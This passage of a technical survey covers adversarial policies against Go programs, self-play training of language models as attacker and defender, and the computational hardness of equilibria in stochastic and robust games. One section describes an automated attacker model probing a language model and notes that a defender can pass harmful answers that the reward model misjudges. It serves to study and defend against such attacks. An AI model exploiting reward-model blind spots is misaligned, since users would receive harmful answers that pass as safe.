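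Wang and co-authors obtained a similar result in 2023 against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker leads KataGo into serious blunders, though it does not play Go well in general. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

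KataGo's developers trained later versions against this attack, but Wang and co-authors found that the weakness persisted. Tseng and co-authors (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some protected against the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the original attack. Go is a favourable case for a defence because the rules are exact, the game is zero-sum and the programs are extremely strong on average.

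These experiments give only a lower bound on exploitability, because a trained attacker may gain less than a best response would. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attacker may miss a weakness because it had too little training, an unsuitable algorithm or bad luck.

A failed attack can be misleading, as the combination lock shows. Suppose a policy plays perfectly unless its opponent makes one particular sequence of 40 binary moves, after which the policy loses. An attacker that tries random sequences for a billion episodes has about a 0.1% chance of finding the right one, so its failure would be almost no evidence about whether the weakness exists. In small games, researchers can avoid this problem by computing the best response exactly, but that is not feasible for Go.

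### Self-play as a defence for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because users can type anything. In the recorded talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) proposed solving it with self-play. One model plays both sides of a zero-sum game, under different instructions. It writes a prompt as the attacker, then answers it as the defender. A separate reward model scores the result. The defender loses if it gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Jaques argues that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt.

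The argument is correct provided that every prompt has an acceptable answer. If an acceptable answer scores 0 and a bad one scores −1, a defender that always chose an acceptable answer would guarantee 0, so the value of the game is 0. An equilibrium defender guarantees this value against every attacker, so it scores 0 on every prompt, including those the attacker never uses at equilibrium.

"Acceptable" here means acceptable to the reward model. If the reward model scores a harmful answer as safe, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium.

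Jaques also limits the guarantee to training that reaches the equilibrium, and no theorem covered so far shows that two roles of one large neural network converge to equilibrium under this kind of training. An approximate equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. If neither side could gain more than 0.005 by deviating, the defender might still give a bad answer to the worst prompt 1% of the time. Someone who submitted that prompt 100 times would then have a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Checking the 0.005 limit would require the best possible attacker, because a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the gain from deviating.

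Jaques reports "up to" 95% fewer harmful outputs than from instruction-tuned models, over several models and benchmarks, with a 5% increase in refusals. The 95% is the best result, not an average, though the written summary of the talk omits the "up to". It is also a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 20% to 1% or from 2% to 0.1%. Jaques also found that self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker alone, which kept producing the same few. The greater variety is a good reason to expect a better defence.

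But benchmarks measure how often a model fails on prompts already collected. The defended Go programs also did better against known attacks, and researchers found their remaining weaknesses only by training new attackers against the finished versions. The talk includes no results from such a test on the language models.

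## Why stationary equilibria and independent no-regret learning are intractable, from 2022

Some kinds of equilibrium probably cannot be computed quickly, even when one designer controls every agent and knows the game exactly.

One-shot games suggest otherwise, because a CCE of a one-shot game is easy to compute. If $P(a)$ is the probability of the joint action $a$ and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, the conditions are

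$$\sum_a P(a)\,\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big] \le 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

These conditions are linear in $P$, so linear programming finds an exact solution. Agents that know nothing about each other's payoffs also approach a CCE if each runs a no-regret algorithm. In stochastic games, however, results since 2022 show that computing stationary equilibria is intractable, and so is independent no-regret learning.

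### Why linear programming no longer works

The most convenient result would be a stationary CCE, which has one distribution over joint actions for each state and draws from it afresh at every visit. One always exists, since every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary CCE. But the conditions are no longer linear. In the junction game, let $p$ be the probability that both vehicles push in Clear, $q$ the total probability that B pushes, and $r$ A's expected payoff at a single stage. A cannot gain by always pushing if

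$$\frac{3}{0.1 + 0.9q} \;\le\; \frac{r}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

The probabilities appear in the denominators because they determine how long play stays in Clear. With more states, the conditions become polynomials of higher degree.

Policies that can depend on the stage avoid this problem. A designer can solve a linear program for each state at the last stage, treat the resulting values as fixed, and move back one stage at a time. For a discounted game, planning about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ stages ahead is enough. That is 46 stages when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the largest possible payoff.

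The resulting policy can differ at every stage, as in the turn-taking game of Zinkevich and colleagues, where this procedure ended in a cycle of five stages. A stationary policy must be a good response to continuation values it produces itself, and there is no last stage to start from.

### What PPAD-hard means

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a network of places joined by one-way links. Each place has at most one link in and one link out, and a short program gives a place's neighbours. One place has a link out but none in. Following the links from there must lead to a dead end, and the task is to find a dead end or another starting point. If the names of the places are 100 bits long, there can be about $10^{30}$ places, and nobody knows a general way to avoid following the links one by one.

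A problem belongs to PPAD if a fast procedure can translate it into the problem of computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, and a PPAD-complete problem, such as computing that equilibrium, is also in PPAD itself. PPAD-hardness is strong evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved this.

### A circuit made of turn-taking states

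Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2022 that stationary CCE are PPAD-hard to compute, even approximately, with two players and a discount factor of 1/2. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved a similar result in the same year.

The proof starts from a circuit whose nodes hold numbers between 0 and 1. Each gate sets the number at one node to a constant, a weighted sum of two other nodes, or the result of comparing two other nodes. The circuit can contain loops, so there may be no order in which to evaluate the gates. For example, a loop can require $x = 1 - x$, which only $x = 1/2$ satisfies. Rubinstein proved that finding numbers that satisfy every gate to within a small constant error is PPAD-complete.

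Daskalakis and colleagues turn the circuit into a game in which only one player has a choice in each state. Every node becomes a state, and its number becomes the probability that the player in control picks action 1 there. One player controls all the nodes, and the other controls extra "helper" states that make the gates work. The simplest case is a gate that copies node $x$ to node $y$:

| State | Who chooses | Action 0 | Action 1 |
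|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | Node player | Go to the helper state | End the game |
| Helper | Helper player | Go to $x$ | Go to $y$ |

The helper player earns 1 whenever the node player picks action 1 at $x$ or $y$. The node player earns 1 when the helper player picks action 1 and loses 1 when the helper player picks action 0.

Suppose that $y$ were larger than $x$. The helper player would then do better by going to $y$, so it would pick action 1. That would make the helper state worth visiting for the node player, who would always pick action 0 at $y$. But then $y$ would be 0, which is not larger than $x$. If $y$ were smaller than $x$, the helper player would go to $x$, the node player would avoid the helper state by ending the game, and $y$ would be 1. At equilibrium, therefore, $y = x$. (This ignores payoffs further ahead, so the discount factor inside such a gadget has to be small.)

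Similar gadgets handle the other gates, and an equilibrium of the whole game gives a solution of the circuit. Combining the gadgets takes some care with only two players, because a node can feed into several gates that require different payoffs for the helper player at that node. Five players provide enough helpers to keep these payoffs separate. For two players, Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite the circuit to avoid these conflicts.

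Correlation doesn't make this game easier. A shared signal helps at the junction because both vehicles act at the same stage. In a turn-taking game, only one player's action matters in each state, and a stationary CCE draws a new recommendation at each visit, so it cannot link choices across states. If each player instead randomises independently with the same probabilities, payoffs and incentives don't change, so every stationary CCE of a turn-taking game gives a stationary Nash equilibrium.

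### Equilibrium from every state or only from the start

How firmly the result is established depends on the states from which the equilibrium conditions must hold. In a perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, whichever state play starts from. The problem is PPAD-hard for this notion at some constant $\varepsilon$ that does not depend on the size of the game.

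The weaker notion limits only the average gain over the possible starting states, so the gain from one state can still be large. If play is equally likely to start in any of 1,000 states, a possible gain of 0.1 from one of them adds only 0.0001 to the average. Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness for this notion when the tolerance is at most $c/S$, where $S$ is the number of states and $c$ is a constant.

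With a constant tolerance, a solution could violate a small fraction of the gates. The problem is still PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, meaning that satisfying *almost* all the gates in a circuit is PPAD-hard. Researchers were still treating this conjecture as an unproved assumption in July 2026. The weaker notion matters because it is the only one that agents can guarantee when they learn purely from play.

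### Why low regret would reveal a Nash equilibrium

Agents may not need to compute an equilibrium explicitly if they all keep their regret low. No efficient algorithm can guarantee an agent low regret against arbitrary opponents, so Foster and colleagues asked the easier question of whether one can give every agent low regret when they all use it. They studied games with a fixed number of stages, where policies may depend on the stage.

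When agents act independently, their joint policy in each episode is a product policy, meaning that they randomise separately. If every agent has low regret after $T$ episodes, the uniform mixture of those $T$ product policies is an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues call such a CCE sparse when $T$ is not too large.

The single coin toss that permanently assigns roles at the junction gives a sparse CCE with $T = 2$, and each of its two product policies is also a Nash equilibrium. Foster and colleagues prove that in certain games every sparse CCE contains something similar.

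Any two-player one-shot game can be turned into a longer game in which the agents play it $H$ times in a row and the state shows their previous actions. To play a sparse CCE of this longer game, a mediator draws one of the $T$ policies at random without revealing which. If none of these policies ever had the agents play close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, then at many stages one of the agents could gain by deviating, provided it knew which policy the mediator had drawn.

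The agent can learn to predict its opponent by watching it play. It starts with equal weight on all $T$ policies and lowers the weight of those that predict the opponent's actions badly. The number of stages it needs grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and in the best case 20 yes-or-no observations single out one policy among a million. The agent can then best-respond to its predictions. If none of the $T$ policies played an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game at any stage, in any state, this would earn the agent more than following the mediator, which contradicts the definition of a CCE. So at least one of them must play such an equilibrium, and a computer can find it by checking every combination of stage, state and policy.

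This argument covers Markov policies. It could fail for history-dependent policies, which can punish an agent that deviates, as with the vehicles that yield under a threat. To prevent such punishment, Foster and colleagues add a third player, the "kibitzer" (a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice). The kibitzer names a player and an action, and receives whatever that player would gain by switching to the action, taken from that player's payoff. Whatever the other players do, the kibitzer can give some advice with which it loses nothing, so they cannot punish it.

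| Number of agents | Policies the agents may use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, known game | Markov | No polynomial-time algorithm, unless PPAD problems have one |
| 3, known game | Any that a circuit of polynomial size can compute | No polynomial-time algorithm, unless PPAD problems have a randomised one |
| $m+1$, unknown game | Any | At least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries to a simulator, with no unproved assumption |

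In the first two rows, let $n$ be the largest of the number of states, actions per agent, stages, and bits needed to write down any payoff or probability. For every constant $C > 4$, the theorems rule out algorithms that bring every agent's average regret down to $n^{-1/C}$ within $n^C$ episodes. Whether the second result also holds for two agents is open. A straightforward extension of the proof to two agents would fail, because Littman and Stone gave a fast algorithm in 2005 for finding Nash equilibria of two-player repeated games.

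The last row holds for $m \ge 2$ and games with $n \le 2m^6$. It requires average regret of at most a constant divided by $m$, and fewer than $e^{cm}$ episodes for some constant $c$. The simulator returns exact payoffs and transition probabilities for any joint action, which is more than agents normally observe. But in one-shot games, regret need not grow with the number of agents.

### Why central planning does not help

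The proofs use only the fact that the output is a fairly short list of product policies. They apply whether the agents learn those policies separately or a central computer with full knowledge of the game computes them, so the intractability does not come from a lack of communication during training.

V-learning doesn't contradict these theorems, because its output can be a mixture of an enormous number of product policies. Foster and colleagues bound this number by $K^{KHS+1}$, where $K$ is the number of training episodes. For the earlier example with ten stages, 100 states and 50 million episodes, the bound has about 385 billion digits. With so many possible policies, the episode could end before an agent worked out which one was in use.

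A shared source of random bits removes the obstacle. The agents can run V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ episodes and play its output for the rest, which keeps regret on the order of $T^{2/3}$. Over a billion episodes, they would train for the first million.

Another way to avoid the intractability is to use a weaker standard of regret. In 2022, Erez and co-authors gave an algorithm for independent agents in a known game whose regret against the best fixed Markov policy is of order $T^{3/4}$. Foster and colleagues don't claim that either benchmark is the right one, but they note that applied work often uses history-dependent policies.

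### One player in control of every transition

Both proofs depend on a link between CCE and Nash equilibria, so stationary CCE might be easy to compute when that link is missing. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller*, tested this idea on games in which both players affect the payoffs but only one, the controller, affects the transitions. In such games, players can act at the same stage and correlation can matter. Earlier work had already shown that a stationary Nash equilibrium is easy to compute when equilibrium collapse occurs.

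The problem is still PPAD-complete, even with two players and two actions each. This holds at a constant tolerance for perfect equilibria. For the weaker notion, it holds at a tolerance of order $1/S^2$, or at a constant tolerance if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true.

The proof uses a circuit with nodes that are 0, 1 or undecided. In each node's state, the second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 if the second player picks action 1. The proof for the weaker notion adds a small bonus to the controller's payoff. A node counts as 1 if the second player picks action 1 there at least three quarters of the time, and as 0 if it does so at most a quarter of the time.

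To build a NOT gate, Farina and colleagues give the controller two actions at the output node. Action 0 leads to the input node, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 0.5. If the input is 0, the input node is worth at most 0.30 to the controller, so it picks action 1. The second player copies that action, and the output is 1. If the input is 1, the input node is worth at least 0.70, so the controller picks action 0 and the output is 0.

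Farina and colleagues also give a small example of a CCE that depends on correlation. In one state the players both pick action 0 with probability 0.8 and both pick action 1 with probability 0.2, so they always match. If they randomised independently at the same rates, they would match only 68% of the time, and the second player could raise this to 80% by always picking action 0, so the independent policies are not an equilibrium.

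The construction uses a discount factor of 1/16, but the result holds for any larger discount factor below 1. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the modified game stays in the same state with probability 99.3% at each stage, so patient players face the same incentives as impatient players in the original game. Hard games with patient players can therefore be ones in which the state rarely changes.

Farina and colleagues had hoped to find a contraction like Shapley's for the single-controller case, rather than rely on the fixed-point proof for general games. Their theorem makes a well-behaved contraction unlikely, because its existence would imply that local search can solve every problem in PPAD.

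### What one seed at the start makes possible

In the same single-controller games, a slightly richer kind of policy is easy to compute. Before play begins, the players draw a shared seed that determines a stationary policy for each of them, and they follow those policies for ever. At the junction, the players would toss a coin once to assign permanent roles, whereas under a stationary CCE they would toss a new coin at every stage.

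No-regret learning works here because the controller alone determines how often play visits each state. The controller's payoff is linear in those visit frequencies, and once they are fixed, the other player's payoff is linear in its own policy. The game is then much like a one-shot game, where standard algorithms keep regret low.

Players who use a seed must remember it, and the guarantee covers only deviations to other stationary policies. A player with memory might infer the seed from the other player's behaviour and exploit it. This can't happen with a stationary CCE, because players can't learn anything about the next recommendation from past play.

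In the following table, all agents see the full state and payoffs have no special structure, except that one row covers only single-controller games.

| Form of the joint policy | CCE of a known game | CCE learned from play | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | Polynomial time, by linear programming | Polynomial time, by no-regret learning | PPAD-hard |
| Stationary | PPAD-hard, even with turn-taking or a single controller | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
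| Stationary after one shared seed, single controller | Polynomial time, against stationary deviations | The method above uses known transition probabilities | Does not apply |
| Markov, may depend on the stage | Polynomial time, by working backwards | Polynomial time, by SPoCMAR | PPAD-hard |
| History-dependent | Polynomial time | Polynomial time, by V-learning | PPAD-hard |
| Short list of product policies | PPAD-hard with two agents (Markov) or three (general) | Also needs exponentially many queries as the number of agents grows | PPAD-hard (a list of one) |

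Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard throughout because one-shot games are a special case. Two-player zero-sum games, where Shapley's iteration works, are much easier.

### When agents do not see the full state

Hidden information makes even a single agent's problem harder, as in the combination lock example. If the learner could see when it left the winning path, it would learn one bit of the secret from each failed episode and open a 20-stage lock by the 21st episode, instead of guessing among about a million combinations.

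Bernstein and co-authors proved in 2002 that planning for two agents that may each see something different is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even if the agents share a payoff and the planner knows the whole model. This planning problem therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, without any assumption about PPAD. However, the result concerns the team's best joint policy, and an equilibrium may be easier to find. Peng and Rubinstein (2024) proved hardness results for CCE in games with incomplete information.

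The positive results in the table can also fail. With V-learning, for example, agents that observe the state differently may replay different training episodes and lose the coordination that the CCE depends on.

### How much the worst case matters

These theorems are all worst-case results. They don't apply to two-player zero-sum games or Markov potential games. At the junction, tossing a public coin at each stage gives a stationary CCE that anyone can find by hand.

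The theorems are also asymptotic. The three-agent theorem of Foster and colleagues applies only when the number of episodes $T$ is below $\exp(\varepsilon^2 n/16)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average regret and $n$ is the size measure defined above. With a million episodes and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $n$ must be at least 2.2 million. Smaller games may be just as difficult, but this proof doesn't cover them.

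Adding a little noise to the payoffs does not make the hard games easy. If the noise changes every payoff by at most $\varepsilon/4$, measured on the per-stage scale, then any stationary $(\varepsilon/2)$-equilibrium of the noisy game is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original. An algorithm that usually succeeded on noisy versions of the hard turn-taking games would therefore solve the originals.

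There is little evidence on typical games. In the random ten-state games of Zinkevich and colleagues, every update rule sometimes failed to find a stationary equilibrium, while one almost always found a cyclic equilibrium. This fits the contrast between stationary and stage-dependent policies. But the result shows only that those rules failed, and other methods might well solve games that small.

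A stationary equilibrium would give a developer a short, fixed policy to inspect, but it is hard to find. Checking a candidate is easier. If the model is known, a computer can quickly calculate the most each agent could gain by deviating from a stationary joint policy, because this is a single-agent problem once the other agents' policies are fixed. A developer can therefore train agents by any method and test the result, but has no guarantee that training will produce a policy that passes.

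Stage-dependent policies are tractable to compute but take longer to inspect than stationary ones. With 100 states and two agents with five actions each, a stationary joint policy is a table of 2,500 probabilities. A stage-dependent policy covering 46 stages has 115,000, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it would need about 1.15 million. Another option is to drop the equilibrium requirement. The rule that both vehicles always yield fits on one line, but either vehicle would gain by breaking it.

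## Equilibria that hold when the model is wrong, from 2023

Developers use a model, usually a simulator, to check that a joint policy is an equilibrium. The real transition probabilities will differ slightly, and with several agents a slight difference can change the equilibrium completely.

### Two almost identical cities

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a fisher and a police officer. In each round, the fisher loses 1 for fishing legally. For fishing illegally, the fisher loses 20 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The officer does best by patrolling when the fishing is illegal and staying away when it is legal. The game's state records how many times the fisher has been punished, and the fisher loses the licence at the hundredth punishment.

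Illegal fishing costs $20p$ on average, so the fisher's best choice switches at $p = 0.05$. The two cities lie on either side of that point:

| | City A, $p = 0.049$ | City B, $p = 0.051$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Illegal fishing, patrols | Legal fishing, no patrols |
| Fisher's average payoff per round | −0.98 | −1 |
| Officer's average payoff per round | 2.90 | 1 |
| Licence | Lost after about 2,000 rounds | Kept |

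The difference hardly affects the fisher, but the officer's payoff falls by two thirds. This can't happen when there is only one agent. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities shift by at most $\sigma$ at each of $H$ stages, the total payoff of any fixed policy changes by at most $\sigma H(H-1)/2$, which is 0.19 for $\sigma = 0.001$ and 20 stages. The same bound applies to the best achievable payoff. Equilibrium payoffs have no such bound, because a nearly indifferent agent can switch actions, and the switch may greatly change another agent's payoff.

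If both players keep city A's policies in city B, neither can gain more than 0.02 per round by deviating. The change is larger when they learn afresh. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, argue that the non-stationarity of joint learning can amplify even a small disturbance, but they don't measure the effect.

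Shi and colleagues' remedy is for both players to prepare for any $p$ within 0.005 of the local value. At worst, illegal fishing then costs 1.08 in city A and 1.12 in city B, so the fisher fishes legally in both. But this only moves the switching point to 0.045. Two cities with $p = 0.0449$ and $p = 0.0451$ would still have opposite equilibria. The example also depends entirely on the cost of punishment, as Shi and colleagues note, because losing the licence doesn't affect later payoffs.

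### Worst cases over an uncertainty set

A robust stochastic game has a nominal model $P^0$ and, for each agent, an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$ of transition models around it. Each agent values a joint policy by its own worst case,

$$V_i^{\pi,\,\mathcal{U}_i} = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_i} V_i^{\pi, P}.$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, the agents choose their policies independently, and none can raise its worst-case payoff by deviating. A robust CCE lets them coordinate through a shared signal, as before.

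Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall introduced the discounted version in 2011, proved that equilibria exist and applied the model to queues. Zhang and co-authors used it in multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020, with a Q-learning method that converges under certain conditions. Finite-sample bounds began to appear in 2023.

Most of these bounds use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With radius $\sigma_i$, an imagined adversary may move up to $\sigma_i$ of the probability from better next states to the worst one. It may do so separately at every stage, for every state and joint action. This independence, called rectangularity, allows an agent to work backwards one stage at a time:

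$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \min_{q\,:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,\,P^0(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \sigma_i}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\, V_i(s').$$

At the junction, Gridlock is the worst state for both vehicles, so the adversary always moves probability from Clear to Gridlock. The robust game is therefore the ordinary game with the discount factor reduced from 0.9 to $0.9(1-\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the fixed roles are still an equilibrium, and they guarantee 15.8 and 5.3 instead of 30 and 10.

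The symmetric equilibrium becomes more dangerous. Each vehicle pushes 14.5% of the time instead of 6.1%, because a vehicle that expects to lose its future payoff anyway has less reason to protect it. If the nominal model is right, gridlock arrives after about 48 stages on average instead of 270. Robustness, which protects the worst-case discounted payoff, can therefore make agents less careful.

### Why one transition is not enough

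V-learning and similar methods update from one observed next state at a time, which works because the observed continuation value is correct on average. Wang gives a small example in which taking the worst case breaks this property.

Suppose two next states are worth 0 and 1 to an agent, and the radius is $1/2$. If the good state has nominal probability $P$, its worst-case probability is $\max(P - 1/2,\, 0)$, which is also the agent's worst-case value. Another agent picks between two actions with equal probability. One joint action leads to the bad state for certain, and the other to the good state.

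The worst cases for the two joint actions are 0 and $1/2$, which average to $1/4$. If the learner averages the transitions first, the good state has probability $1/2$, and the worst case is 0. The correct value under the robust game's definition is $1/4$, because the adversary may respond to the joint action.

The same numbers show that no function of a single observed next state can give the right worst case on average for all transition probabilities. To be right when either state is certain, the function would have to return 0 for the bad state and $1/2$ for the good one. For a joint action that leads to both states with equal probability, it would then average $1/4$, but the right answer is 0.

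Wang's algorithm instead asks the simulator for $n$ next states from the same state and joint action, and computes the worst case around the observed frequencies. The average of this estimate is off by at most

$$\frac{\text{range of the continuation values}}{2\sqrt{n}},$$

however many states there are. A batch of 100 keeps this error within 5% of the range. The agents all use the same batch, each with its own radius and continuation values, and each runs a bandit learner as in V-learning. Training starts at the last stage and works backwards, and the output is a Markov policy. A simulator can supply such batches easily, but a vehicle on a road can't return to the same situation a hundred times on request.

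### The price in samples

Two other approaches avoid the curse of multiagents by changing the uncertainty set. Jiao and Li (2024) let the adversary choose the next state with a fixed probability $\theta$ and otherwise use the nominal model. The worst case is then $1-\theta$ times the ordinary expectation plus $\theta$ times the value of the worst state. Averaging before or after taking the worst case now gives the same value, and with $\theta = 1/2$ both calculations in Wang's example give $1/4$. But the adversary is weaker: when the two next states are equally likely, it can lower the good one's probability only to $1/4$, whereas a total variation set of radius $1/2$ allows it to fall to zero.

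In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) average the transitions over the other agents' actions and put the uncertainty set around the result. This makes the worst case in the example 0 by definition and makes the set depend on the policies. In their conference slides, they justify this approach with evidence from behavioural economics that people often apply their caution to the expected outcome of everyone else's behaviour. That evidence supports using such sets to describe people more than it supports using them to design vehicles.

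The table compares the bounds, where $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and one divided by the smallest radius (or by $\theta$). The last two columns use 1,000 states, five actions per agent, 20 stages, a radius or $\theta$ of 0.1, and a tolerance of 1 out of a maximum total payoff of 20. All four results assume a generative model.

| Result | Uncertainty set | Output | Samples | 2 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
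| Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | Total variation, for each joint action | Nash equilibrium or CCE | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.0\times10^{9}$ | $7.8\times10^{14}$ |
| Jiao and Li | Adversary takes over with probability $\theta$ | CCE | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $8.0\times10^{8}$ | $4.0\times10^{9}$ |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Total variation, around transitions averaged over the others' actions | CCE | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | $6.4\times10^{12}$ | $3.2\times10^{13}$ |
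| Wang | Total variation, for each joint action | CCE | $S \max_i A_i\, H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $1.6\times10^{14}$ | $1.6\times10^{14}$ |

Only the first and last rows use the same uncertainty set, and with these numbers Wang's bound is the smaller of the two for ten or more agents. At a million simulated transitions per second, $1.6\times10^{14}$ samples would take about five years. Including the theorem's constant of 8,224 and its logarithm raises the figure for ten agents to about $2.7\times10^{19}$, at a failure probability of 1%.

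These are upper bounds, and nobody has proved that learning needs this many samples. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $SH^3D\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, which is $4\times10^8$ here. This bound applies when the learner fixes its queries in advance, whereas Wang's algorithm chooses them as it learns. Wang leaves open whether the $\varepsilon^4$ can become $\varepsilon^2$ without bringing back the product of action counts.

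Once the radius exceeds $1/H$, all four bounds fall as it grows. With a radius of 0.5, Wang's figure drops by a factor of 625. A more powerful adversary shrinks the differences between continuation values, much as a lower discount factor would, so the agents have less to learn about the distant future, but they also get a weaker guarantee.

### Hardness and the link to regularisation

Robustness can remove the property of two-player zero-sum games that made Shapley's iteration work, a minimax value that both players share. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Row or Column wins 1 from the other. With an uncertainty radius of 0.1, each player prepares for winning only 40% of the time and so values the game at −0.2. These worst-case values sum to −0.4, even though the actual payoffs always sum to zero. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, point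 out that such a game has to be treated as a general-sum game, without a shared minimax value.

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie proved in *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) that robust Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute even in two-player zero-sum games where only the payoffs are uncertain. They also proved that a robust game is equivalent to an ordinary game with regularised payoffs when the adversary makes one choice per state without seeing the actions.

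A one-shot game shows how the link works. Row plays the mixture $x$, Column plays $y$, and $R$ is the table of Row's nominal payoffs. Row prepares for errors in the table whose squares add up to at most $\alpha^2$. The worst such error gives Row

$$x^\top R\,y - \alpha\,\|x\|\,\|y\|,$$

where $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared probabilities. The penalty is lower for a player that randomises, since $\|x\|$ is 1 for a certain action and 0.71 for an even mixture of two. It resembles the entropy bonuses that help learners converge, and policies trained with a suitable bonus are robust to a corresponding set of errors.

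Column has the same penalty, so both players lose from it and the game is no longer zero-sum. The problem becomes easier if each player worries only about errors attached to its own actions. The penalties are then $\alpha\|x\|$ for Row and $\alpha\|y\|$ for Column. Adding a term that only the opponent controls doesn't change a player's incentives, so the players might as well be playing a zero-sum game in which Row receives

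$$x^\top R\,y - \alpha\|x\| + \alpha\|y\|.$$

Convex optimisation can solve this game efficiently. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie give polynomial-time algorithms for a class of stochastic games whose uncertainty separates by player in this way.

Two weaker goals remain tractable when the adversary responds to each joint action. A player that only wants to protect itself can run Shapley's iteration with the worst-case continuation value in every cell of the matrix. Computing a robust CCE with a stage-dependent policy also requires only one linear program per state and stage, as in ordinary games.

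### Learning without a simulator

Agents that learn from real interaction face a harder problem, because the worst case may involve states that never occur during training. Suppose a road never ices over while the vehicles learn, but their uncertainty set allows a 10% chance of ice at every stage. The value of a policy then depends on how well the vehicles drive on ice, which they can't learn from experience.

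*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) constructs two-player games in which every algorithm has robust regret of at least order $\sigma H K$ over $K$ episodes. With a radius of $\sigma = 0.1$ and $H = 20$ stages, the regret per episode is about 2 before constants, and it doesn't shrink with experience. Farhat and colleagues prove a similar result, with regret of order $K \min\{H, \prod_i A_i\}$. They also find that, even without unseen states, regret must grow at least like $\sqrt{K\prod_i A_i}$ in some games. Their algorithm combines worst-case planning around an estimated model with the usual optimism bonus.

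Zheng and Lin avoid the first problem by assuming that each agent always has some state whose value to it is exactly 0. One way to ensure this is to add a "fail" state that gives zero reward forever. The worst the adversary can do is then to send play there, and the learner knows that state's value without visiting it. At the junction, gridlock is such a state. The assumption suits fatal accidents, but vehicles trained under it don't learn how to recover from ice.

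Under this assumption and a further condition on the features, their regret is at most of order $dHD\sqrt{K}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 50 features, 20 stages and a radius of 0.1, the bound on average regret falls to 1 per episode after about $10^8$ episodes. The features describe joint actions, so $d$ may have to grow with the number of agents.

Ma and co-authors (2023) had earlier adapted V-learning to robust games, with a bound that depends on the largest number of actions any one player has. According to Zheng and Lin, the result requires the radius to be at most the larger of $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$ and $p_{\min}/H$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability. With 1,000 states, 20 stages, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the radius can't exceed 0.0005.

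### Long-run averages

The bounds so far cover a fixed number of stages. Roch and Wang study agents that care about their average payoff over unlimited time. They construct a zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no stationary robust equilibrium. Ordinary average-payoff games can also lack a stationary equilibrium, but uncertainty adds another cause. A small change in policy can let the adversary trap play in a different group of states, so the worst-case average jumps.

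A stationary equilibrium provably exists if play keeps returning to every state under every deterministic joint policy and every model in the set. A second theorem covers a broader class, called weakly communicating games. Equilibria of discounted robust games with $\gamma$ close to 1 can approximate these equilibria.

The junction violates these conditions, and the definition is uninformative there. For any positive radius, the adversary eventually sends play to Gridlock permanently. Every joint policy then has a worst-case average of zero, so all of them are robust equilibria, including the one in which both vehicles always push.

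### False observations

An agent may also have a correct model of the world but see the wrong state. For example, if a light at the junction tells the vehicles whose turn it is to push, an attacker who can show each vehicle a different light can make both push at once. The junction still behaves exactly as in the model, so an uncertainty set for the transitions does not cover the attack unless it happens to allow the same outcome.

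If the attacker can always swap the two signals, the light carries no reliable information, and a vehicle must ignore it to be safe. More generally, the agents face a game with a partly hidden state, in which the attacker chooses what to hide after studying their policies. Han and co-authors (2022) showed that such games need not have a robust Nash equilibrium, or even a policy that is best from every starting state. They proposed maximising the worst-case value averaged over starting states instead, and proved that a policy that does so exists whenever states and actions are finite. He and co-authors (2023) gave conditions under which an equilibrium does exist.

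### Whose worst case?

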